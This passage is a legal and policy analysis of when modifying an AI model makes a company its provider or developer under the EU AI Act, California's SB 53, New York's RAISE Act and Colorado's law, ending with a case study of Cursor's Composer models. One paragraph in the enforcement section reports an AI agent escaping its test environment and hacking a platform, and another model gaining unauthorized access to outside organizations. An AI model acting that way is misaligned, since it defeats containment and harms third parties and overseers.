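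A similar gap exists at the threshold for systemic risk, which is 10^25 operations. Suppose a model is trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24, or 22% of the original compute. The total is 1.1 × 10^25. The Commission's counting rules include the compute used to produce any existing weights a developer starts from, so the modified model is above the threshold. But the original provider's model was below it, and the modifier added less than one third of the original compute.

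Under the April draft, as Mason Hayes & Curran explain, a modifier in this situation could have acquired the systemic-risk duties if it knew, or should have known, that the combined total exceeded 10^25. The final section on modifiers covers only models that already had systemic risk before the modification. The Commission could still find the change in risk significant, or formally designate the model as one with systemic risk, but the modifier would not learn this from the one-third rule.

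### The original provider's later versions

The significant-change test applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, regardless of how much further training the provider does or what it names the result. Work a contractor does on the provider's behalf also counts as part of that model.

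This sometimes makes the law stricter. A provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. It must also track its total compute in case later training takes the model past 10^25 operations.

But the rule can also delay a provider's duties. Companies that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Suppose a company released a model in June 2025, then used the same amount of compute again to train it further and released the result under a new name in 2026. Legally, this is still the 2025 model, so the company can wait until 2027. If an unrelated company had done the same training on the same weights, it would probably count as the provider of a new model and have to comply immediately.

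In its questions and answers, the European Commission accepts that the transition period may apply to a release "happening now", and that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is a new model. It chose the rule for legal certainty, because companies constantly make small changes and nobody has found a good way to separate minor changes from major ones. The April draft had tried to define when a company's changes to its own model create a new one, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The final approach is simpler, but it draws the line at pre-training, while developers increasingly improve models through later training. The case-by-case test does not solve this problem because it does not apply to the original provider.

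### A licence that excludes the EU

A company can also become a model's provider without changing it. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian software company, which builds it into a tutoring app and sells the app in France. Normally the American developer is the model's provider, even though it supplied nothing in Europe itself. But if the developer has excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the Canadian company becomes the provider instead.

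This is understandable. A developer that really stays out of Europe should not acquire duties there just because a customer ignored its terms, and the Commission wants someone to be responsible for every model in use in the EU. But the duties move to a company that may know very little about the model. The Canadian company can't limit its documentation to its own changes, because it made none. It would have to describe how someone else trained the model and summarize data it has probably never seen. It may have to get this information from the developer or stop selling the app in France.

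It also could not easily rely on the exemption for open-source models. That exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use the model freely, which seems incompatible with a ban on use in the EU.

A developer that writes the exclusion into its licence but knowingly profits from European use is using the exclusion to avoid the rules. The Commission does not discuss this case, but its guidelines leave room for it to decide that an exclusion is not "clear and unequivocal" when the developer's conduct contradicts it. The SEC's circumvention rule for shareholders of record is more explicit, because it also covers what a company has reason to know.

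### Who controls the weights

The one-third rule requires the Commission to identify who modified the model, which is difficult when the developer fine-tunes it on a customer's data and keeps the weights. In a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor.

When a developer fine-tunes its own model for a customer, the developer seems to be the one modifying it. If so, the result is another version of the developer's existing model, and the customer does not become a provider, even if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the original compute. A customer that downloads the same model and does the same training itself would become a provider.

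The difference has a functional reason, which is that a company that controls the weights can test the modified model, correct it or withdraw it. The arrangement also leaves someone responsible, unlike a chain of small modifications. But the customer may have chosen all the data that made the model dangerous, and the developer may not have looked at that data.

Control of the weights is only one factor in the case-by-case assessment, so the European Commission can already consider who made these choices. On the related question of who develops a model when another firm trains it, the Commission looks at who is in charge contractually, economically or technically. A customer that designs the whole project might be in charge economically while the firm training the model is in charge technically, and the Commission has not said which matters more.

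### A taxonomy of avoidance

*Red Teaming AI Policy*, by Yew and colleagues, sorts possible ways around the AI Act into three tiers by how much of the Act a company hopes to escape.

| Tier | The company's aim | Possible strategies | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Escape the Act entirely | Put a human or a simple rule-based program between the AI's output and the user, or keep the AI outside the EU | Seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make crops that did not count as genetically modified |
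| Exemptions | Qualify for an exception | Describe commercial work as research, or release an "open" model that few others can afford to run | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research |
| Categories | Accept regulation, but in a lighter category | Distil a large model into one below the compute threshold, or choose tests on which a model looks weak | Chrysler designed a small vehicle to count as a light truck, which faced less demanding environmental rules |

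A licence that excludes the EU resembles the first-tier strategies, although it moves the duties to another company instead of removing them. Splitting a modification into stages belongs in the third tier, because the company remains subject to the Act but tries to avoid being classed as a provider. Yew and colleagues published their paper in June 2025, before the Commission finished its guidelines, so they do not discuss the one-third rule.

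Companies and governments have exploited legal categories in other fields, but these precedents don't show how often AI companies will do so. Yew and colleagues had few documented cases to draw on, and they note that courts may interpret the Act in ways that defeat some of these strategies. The drafters anticipated one of the strategies in Recital 22, which extends the Act to companies outside the EU whose systems produce output intended for use there, and gives preventing circumvention as a reason.

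Most companies that modify models currently have little reason to avoid the one-third threshold, because they use far less compute than that. If they did cross it, their duties would usually cover only their own changes. A company making a large modification to a systemic-risk model has a much stronger incentive to stay below the threshold. For the rest, the more immediate problem is that the threshold misses small but consequential changes by companies that aren't trying to avoid it.

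Yew and colleagues recommend independent risk assessments and technical standards for counting compute when training is spread over many devices. The standards would help with disputes over the total but would not stop someone from making a dangerous change with very little compute.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can request information, evaluate models and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says that its AI Office, which supervises these models, prefers to begin with technical discussions and may use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

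The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests concerned security and copyright and went to more than 30 providers (Global Relay, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). The Commission did not initially name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

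In October, Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

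A Commission spokesman had already warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). None of the publicly reported enforcement has depended on whether a company that modified someone else's model had become its provider. Companies therefore still don't know whether the Commission would act against a modifier that used far less than a third of the original compute but made the model much more dangerous.

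## Compute thresholds in California and New York

The European Commission uses its one-third figure to help apply a broader test of whether someone has changed a model significantly. California and New York set a compute threshold without a broader test. If a company has never used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and doesn't plan to, neither state's law on the most advanced models applies to it, however capable its products are.

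California's compute threshold comes from SB 1047, a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Legislators rewrote its definitions several times, partly because they disagreed about what should happen when developers learn to do more with less computation.

### The drafts of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required the developers of "covered models" to assess whether a model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and to be able to shut it down. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces the version the state Senate passed in May 2024. That version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with fewer operations if one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained above that threshold in 2024.

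The performance clause was meant to keep the bill from going out of date. If developers had found a way to get the same results with a tenth of the computation, the bill would have covered a model trained with 10^25 operations, so a company could not have escaped it by training more efficiently, whatever its motive. But the clause required a judgement about what performance was reasonable to expect, and there was no usable reference point. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, knew of no model above 10^26 operations at the end of 2024, so nobody could have measured how well a 2024 model of that size performed.

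After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance clause and added a cost threshold. By June, the bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Small companies could then be confident that the bill did not cover them. Because the calculation used average prices, a large company could not lower its figure by negotiating a discount.

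The cost condition narrowed the bill, and would have narrowed it further as computation became cheaper. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million. If the price then fell by three quarters, a company could use 4 × 10^26 operations before reaching the cost limit. From 2027 a state agency could have revised the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million limit.

The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model, and the final text added that the fine-tuning had to cost more than $10 million. To apply this test, the company needed to know that the original was a covered model but, unlike under the EU's one-third rule, not exactly how much compute it had taken. The drawback of a fixed threshold is that its share of the original compute varies.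 It is 30% for the smallest covered model and 3% for one trained with 10^27 operations.

The fine-tuning clause also seems to have left a gap. Pistillo and Villalobos read it as applying only if the starting model was already covered. On that reading, a company could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10^25, for a total of 1.8 × 10^26, without being covered by the bill.

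A "covered model derivative" was an exact copy of a covered model, a copy connected to tools or other software, or a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. Making a derivative did not make anyone a developer. The original developer had to take reasonable precautions against derivatives causing critical harm. This kept somebody responsible for small changes. It would also have treated the two hiring firms alike if both had started with a covered model, since both products would have been derivatives and neither firm a developer. But original developers had to anticipate what strangers would do, which is hardest for those who publish their weights. The duty to be able to shut a model down covered only the copies a developer controlled.

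In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold.

### What SB 53 counts

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its definitions, in the text reproduced by AGORA, build on one another:

1. A **foundation model** is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.
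2. A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".
3. A **frontier developer** is a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train it.
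4. A **large frontier developer** also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a frontier model, covering its intended uses and similar facts, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments.

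The counting rule closes the gap in SB 1047 for a company working alone. If it trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. The company is still covered if it abandons its plans to release the model, because its status depends on training it. But the requirement for broad data and general output excludes specialized models of the kind Newsom had mentioned, such as one built only to design proteins, regardless of how much computation they took.

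### Two firms and one model

Suppose two unaffiliated firms each supply 6 × 10^25 operations to train one general-purpose model. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds California's threshold of 10^26, so the model is a frontier model regardless of who supplied the computation. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and each firm has used 40% less than the threshold. On a literal reading, neither firm is a frontier developer.

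A court might avoid this result if the firms worked together. It could treat their joint venture as the person who trained the model, or decide that each firm "used" all the computation in a project it helped to direct. SB 53's definitions don't include "person", so both arguments are possible.

They are harder to make if the firms had no dealings with each other. Suppose the first firm publishes its model and the second downloads it and continues training. The first firm never trained a frontier model. Whether the second did so as a frontier developer depends on how the definitions interact. Neil Chilson, a critic of the bill, argued in *More on SB 53* that only a person's own computation counts, so companies that customize someone else's model have no duties. A reader replied that the counting rule expressly includes the original training run. If so, the second firm's total is 1.2 × 10^26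 operations.

Both readings have awkward results. On the reader's interpretation, anyone who fine-tunes a published frontier model might become a frontier developer. The first hiring firm would have to publish a transparency report after using 6 × 10^18 operations of its own, less than a ten-millionth of the threshold. That fits badly with the legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. On Chilson's interpretation, a company with billions in revenue can license a large model, train it further with up to 10^26 operations and have no duties under the law. Chilson expected this to become the usual way large companies use such models, mainly because it is cheaper than building one, and predicted that California would then regulate it.

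Even if the two firms were subsidiaries of the same parent, their compute might not be combined under SB 53, which combines the revenue of affiliates but has no such provision for compute. The state could argue that the parent trained the model, but it would have to show who directed the work. SB 1047 included a clause on corporate structures adopted to avoid liability.

### Models that someone else has modified

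A frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Chilson objected that the law does not specify who must have made the modification. The original developer might be liable for failing to report on a modification it did not know about, especially if it had published the weights and the modifier was anonymous. He proposed a sentence to rule this out, but the enacted text does not include one.

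The fear seems exaggerated. The duty arises when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, and "deploy" means making a model available to a third party. An original developer does not deploy a version that someone else made and released. The more likely problem is that nobody has to report. If Chilson is right about whose computation counts, the modifier isn't a frontier developer, and the derivatives clause that would have covered the situation was in SB 1047, which was vetoed.

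The statute doesn't define "substantially modified", so large developers also have considerable freedom to decide when a change to their own models is big enough to require a new report. Each must describe in its published plan how it makes that decision.

Incident reports are a partial exception. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", normally within 15 days of discovering them. These include deaths caused by someone modifying the weights without authorization. If an outsider modifies a freely published model that is then used to help carry out an attack, the original developer may also have to report it, depending on whether the modified model is still one of "its" models.

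### Who can change the number

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Amendments published in September 2025, days before the final votes, removed this power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this among several changes made to answer the bill's opponents. Another change excluded all foundation models below the compute threshold.

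The Department of Technology will now recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The committee acknowledged that more efficient training might reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous model, and that compute might stop being the best measure. The department may therefore recommend criteria based on a model's capabilities. A California statute passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect at the start of 2028, more than two years after Newsom signed SB 53.

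An official with power to revise the threshold could have acted sooner, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. But companies can challenge a regulation on grounds that don't apply to a statute, such as that the agency exceeded its authority. A court struck down the SEC's dealer rule on that ground. California's statutory threshold is more secure in court, but companies that benefit from an outdated number can lobby the legislature to keep it.

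### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further than SB 53 by covering some models made through "knowledge distillation". Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models distilled from them if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

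This was a functional test with a low cost threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24, so the act would have covered a company that distilled a frontier model after it used a twentieth of the computation that other developers could use before it applied to them. But the company would have needed to know how large the teacher model was, which developers often keep secret, and the state would have had to prove where the training data came from.

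Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendment replaced the whole original article, and the distillation clause seems to have been dropped. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the new definition of a frontier model is California's compute test. A company can now distil a frontier model with 5 × 10^25 operations and remain below the threshold.

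The amendment also changed who counts as a large developer. The original act set a threshold of $100 million in spending on computation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the new test is based on revenue, which brings it closer to California's.

New York kept one useful difference. Its definition of a "person", reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026), includes a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". If the two firms with 6 × 10^25 operations each had trained their model together, New York could treat them as one person who used 1.2 × 10^26. The definition could also cover two subsidiaries of one parent. It would not cover a firm that downloaded an unrelated firm's model and trained it further, because the two did not act together. The definition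 is therefore a narrow anti-avoidance rule that requires proof of cooperation but not of motive.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week after the portal opened, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027.

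### Colorado's test of new risks

Colorado's 2024 act defined developers without a compute threshold, covering both those who built an AI system and those who "intentionally and substantially" modified one. A modification qualified if it was deliberate and created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment by an AI system. MultiState notes that bills in other states took a similar approach.

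This was a functional standard. It did not matter whether a company had changed a model's weights or the software around them, so either hiring firm could have become a developer by making its system more likely to reject older applicants. A company that retrained a system extensively without adding such a risk would not have become one. But a company that modified a system had to work out which risks were new, and it might not have the original developer's test results.

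Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, so nobody will find out how well the test works. For someone who modifies a system, the main question under the 2026 statute is what the system is used for afterward. That is easier to answer than whether the change added a risk of discrimination.

### Four gaps in a compute threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways to make a model more capable without crossing a training threshold. Their analysis predates SB 53 and covers the AI Act, SB 1047 and a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The last column below applies their analysis to California's current law.

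| Technique | Estimated effect | Treatment under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | An extra 14.4% of training compute produces a detectable general improvement | Counts when a developer fine-tunes its own model, but disputed for someone else's |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Up to about 10 times less training compute | The student's training counts, but the teacher's apparently does not |
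| Expanding a model by adding untrained parts to it | 20–76% less training compute | All of the developer's training counts, with no adjustment for the saving |
| Extra computation at the time of use | About 100 times less training compute, in exchange for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request | Does not count |

The fine-tuning figure comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates training compute to a model's test loss, its prediction error on text it has not seen. In the formula they use, the loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. Measured losses vary by about 1% by chance, so the authors look for an improvement of 2%. The required increase in compute is

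0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4%. They round this up to 15% and propose counting fine-tuning only above that level, in one stage or several, so that regulators can ignore the tens of thousands of lightly modified models online. This is less than half the EU's one-third figure. Like the EU's figure, though, it is a poor guide to particular abilities. The authors themselves mention a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute.

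The evidence on reusing models is mixed. In kickstarting, a new model learns from existing ones and can later surpass them. In one experiment, the new model matched a model trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. The tenfold estimate for distillation is based partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers, which doesn't measure the reduction in training compute. In the experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best students needed 60% less compute than ordinary models of equal performance, only a 2.5-fold reduction.

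They suggest either covering every student whose teacher was above the threshold, as New York's original act partly did, or lowering the threshold tenfold for students. They also describe a company that trains a large "incognito" teacher, never releases it, and sells only a small student. SB 53 partly deals with this, because training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer even if the teacher stays private. A large developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But if the student is below 10^26 operations, the company need not publish a report about the model customers use.

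Expanding a smaller model into a larger one can save up to three quarters of the training because part of the larger model is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 operations, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious.

Computation at the time of use has the largest estimated effect. For mathematics and coding, the authors estimate that 100,000 to a million times more computation per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. Few companies could afford this for ordinary customers because the expense recurs with every request, which the authors think may limit the problem. The expense would matter less to someone who needed a single answer, such as a way into a bank's network.

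These are rough estimates. Most come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings, often with models that are now small and old, and there is no reason to assume that the savings multiply when a developer combines techniques. A law that adjusted its threshold for each technique would also require regulators to know how every model was made. SB 53's single number is much simpler but ignores most of these differences.

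### An outdated threshold or an avoided one

By late 2026, many leading models were below the threshold. In early December, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He added that people often overestimate the company's training compute, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published at about the same time, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported the test losses of the company's models after pre-training. Anthropic's compute figures include the training that follows pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post pointed out that because McCandlish said only "most",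 the largest models, such as Fable, may have used more.

Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for frontier models, so most of the year's Claude releases would not need one. Anthropic publishes safety information about its models anyway.

This doesn't mean that Anthropic is avoiding the law. A threshold becomes outdated when better methods let developers match older, larger models with less computation. They would save money by doing so even if there were no law. A company avoids a threshold when it chooses its methods to stay below it, which can leave the same models outside the law.

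The available evidence suggests that the threshold is ageing, rather than that companies are designing models to stay below it. According to McCandlish, many of the models used far less than 10^26 operations, but a company designing to the limit would have reason to use most of its allowance. French firms, for example, cluster just below fifty employees, the point at which additional legal duties begin. Anthropic also supported SB 53. In March 2025, when no American law in force attached duties to the 10^26 figure, the company had already said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model, in a statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025). It expected future models to be much bigger. The motives of other developers remain unknown, and few of them have published comparable figures.

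The appropriate remedy depends on why models fall below the threshold. If the threshold is outdated, a legislature can lower it, though a lower number would also cover more models that pose little risk. If companies are designing models to stay below the threshold, they can do the same with a lower one. An anti-avoidance rule based on motive could apply to those companies, but not to a company that trained efficiently to save money. The performance clause in the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have worked in both situations if there had been a way to determine how well the reference model performed.

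### Chips built to an export limit

Chip export controls are a clear example of a company designing a product to a technical limit. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. The score was calculated from the number of operations per second and the number of bits in each. Large training runs depend on both processing performance and fast data exchange, because thousands of chips must share their results.

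Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions, with a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second and a processing performance score of 4,992. Within about a month the company had a version for China, the A800, with the same processing performance but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it made the H800 the same way from its newer and faster H100. Nvidia did this openly and complied with the rule. Like a business giving up two of the four corporate features under the old tax test, it gave up the feature that mattered least to its customers. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips.

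In October 2023 the department removed the transfer rate from the test, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to restrict a chip. This covered the A800 and the H800. The department also added limits based on performance density, the score divided by the area of the chip, to stop companies from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The rule set a lower limit of 2,400 for some chips, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368. The H20's fast memory made it well suited to running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and it began granting them that summer.

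## Cursor's Composer models, built on Kimi K2.5

The coding company Cursor built its Composer models on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Nothing suggests that Cursor had any law in mind when it did so, unlike Nvidia, which designed its chips around a legal limit. But the European Commission expected few modifications to reach its one-third threshold, and by Cursor's own account Composer passed it many times over. This makes Composer a real case on which to compare the results of several tests of developer status.

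### How the base model became public

Cursor, a San Francisco company, sells a code editor with an AI agent that reads, writes and runs programs. It released its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026. In the launch post, Cursor called Composer 2 "frontier-level" for coding but did not name the model it was built on, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) notes.

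A user called Fynn worked out within hours that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy server and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5 and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. Skila reports that Moonshot's head of pre-training also checked Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and found that it matched Kimi's exactly.

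Cursor then confirmed the connection. In a post quoted by techbird365's *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026), Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, wrote that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute in the finished model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports this as a quarter of the pre-training, but Robinson was referring to all the compute. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership.

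Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training. Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large dataset of mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and was rewarded for good solutions. This second phase updated all of the model's weights.

Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the model was built from Kimi K2.5 and that Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as before. Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of the model's compute to Cursor's own training. Build Fast with AI, reading a chart on that page, splits the other 15% equally between Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2, the earlier model that Moonshot extended to make K2.5.

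SpaceX later bought Cursor for $60 billion, completing the purchase on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). It renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November.

### Working out the compute

If the base accounts for a quarter of Composer 2's compute, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot, which is nine times the EU indicator of one third. For Composer 2.5, the ratio is 85 ÷ 15, or about 5.7, which is 17 times the indicator.

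We can calculate these ratios without knowing how much compute Moonshot used, but we need that figure to apply the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Moonshot has published enough to estimate it. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token. The usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token should count only those 32 billion. Counting all the parameters would make the estimate more than 30 times too high.

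Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, report training on 15.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi team's report on the later model, adds about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, then another 0.7 trillion in a later stage. The total is 31.2 trillion, so the base took about

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.12 × 10^13) ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations.

The two Kimi stages are almost equal in size, which fits the even split on Cursor's chart.

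| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's share of the compute | 25% | 15% |
| Base model's compute | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Cursor's own compute | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Total | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Cursor's compute as a multiple of the EU indicator | 9 | 17 |

The estimate leaves out Moonshot's own reinforcement learning and the small image-processing part of the model, so the true figures may be higher. Composer 2 would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations only if the base had taken four times the estimate, and Composer 2.5 only if it had taken two and a half times the estimate. Composer 2 also could not plausibly fall below 10^25, because the base would then have taken less than 2.5 × 10^24 operations, and training Kimi K2 on its first 15.5 trillion tokens alone took about 3 × 10^24.

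A bigger uncertainty is what compute Cursor counted. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at each task before its weights are updated. This can use a lot of compute, and Cursor has not explained how its percentages treat it. When the base model has no systemic risk, compute counts only if it contributes directly to updating the weights, and lawyers could argue over whether generating attempts does. Still, the Commission would have to exclude 89% of Cursor's compute to bring Composer 2 down to the indicator, and 94% for Composer 2.5.

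### Provider of what?

The one-third figure is only an indicator of a significant change, but exceeding it ninefold is strong evidence of one. If Composer 2 is a general-purpose model, Cursor is almost certainly its provider in the EU.

Cursor's duties could also be heavier than Moonshot's. The estimate for Kimi K2.5 is below 10^25 operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Composer 2 is above that level even if only Cursor's own 1.8 × 10^25 operations are counted. Cursor would therefore have to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks. The Act allows a provider to argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

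The two companies may also have different deadlines. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025 and then roughly doubled the model's training to make Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot had placed Kimi K2 on the EU market before 2 August 2025, it could argue that Kimi K2.5 is legally the same model and that the company has until August 2027 to comply. Cursor, as a new provider, could not use that argument for Composer.

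All this assumes that a coding model is general-purpose. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, told Bloomberg that Composer 2 had trained only on code and "won't be able to write poems", according to The Decoder. That can apply only to Cursor's part of the training, because the base model had already learned from trillions of tokens of general text and images. The technical report describes even Cursor's data as "code-dominated". Kimi promotes the base model for spreadsheets, slide decks and long documents. But Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls Composer 2.5 a "coding specialist" and presents Grok 4.5 as the company's first model for more than software engineering.

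Composer 2 used about 240 times the Commission's usual cutoff of 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model. The exception for narrow models depends on what a model can competently do, so someone would have to test Composer on work outside coding, such as writing poems or preparing tax returns. Training on code may have weakened its other abilities without removing them. A test based on how a company describes its product would be easier to apply, but the company could then escape the rules by advertising only one use.

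If Composer were too narrow to count as a general-purpose model, Moonshot would be the only provider of one in this case. Cursor would have avoided that status by making the model much less general, even though a large change in generality is one of the changes that normally create a new provider. Specialization doesn't necessarily make a model safer, since skill at writing software is also useful for attacking it.

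### The successor and California's threshold

California's SB 53 leaves unclear whether a company that modifies a model must count the compute used to train the base model toward its own total. The answer doesn't matter for Composer, because even the combined total is below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. These models therefore don't make anyone a frontier developer under SB 53.

Cursor's next model could exceed the threshold. In May, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, using ten times more total compute. Ten times Composer 2.5's total would be 4 × 10^26 operations, four times the threshold.

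Grok 4.5, which the two companies trained together, came out on 8 July, though not at first in the EU, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In its announcement, Cursor did not disclose the model's training compute or identify it as the larger model promised in May. If training used more than 10^26 operations, two companies under separate ownership had trained one frontier model, since SpaceX did not complete its purchase of Cursor until August. California would then have to decide how much of the computation each company had "used". New York's definition of a person, which includes groups acting in concert, would avoid this problem once it takes effect. SpaceXAI may in any case be a frontier developer because of its other models.

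### Brand, control and benchmark results

Composer 2 carried only Cursor's name at launch, so a test based on brand would have identified Cursor without any arithmetic. But a model's name can change while its weights stay the same. A user in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* quoted a clause from Kimi K2.5's licence that requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, or more than 100 million monthly users, to "prominently display" the Kimi K2.5 name. If that clause applied to Cursor, its editor should have shown both names, although the agreement through Fireworks may have set other terms. Later, xAI's *Composer 2.5* announced that the model was available in xAI's own coding tool. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), that tool and Cursor's editor now share the Grok Build name.

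The EU definition is less easily confused than a pure brand test, because it also asks who developed the model or had it developed.

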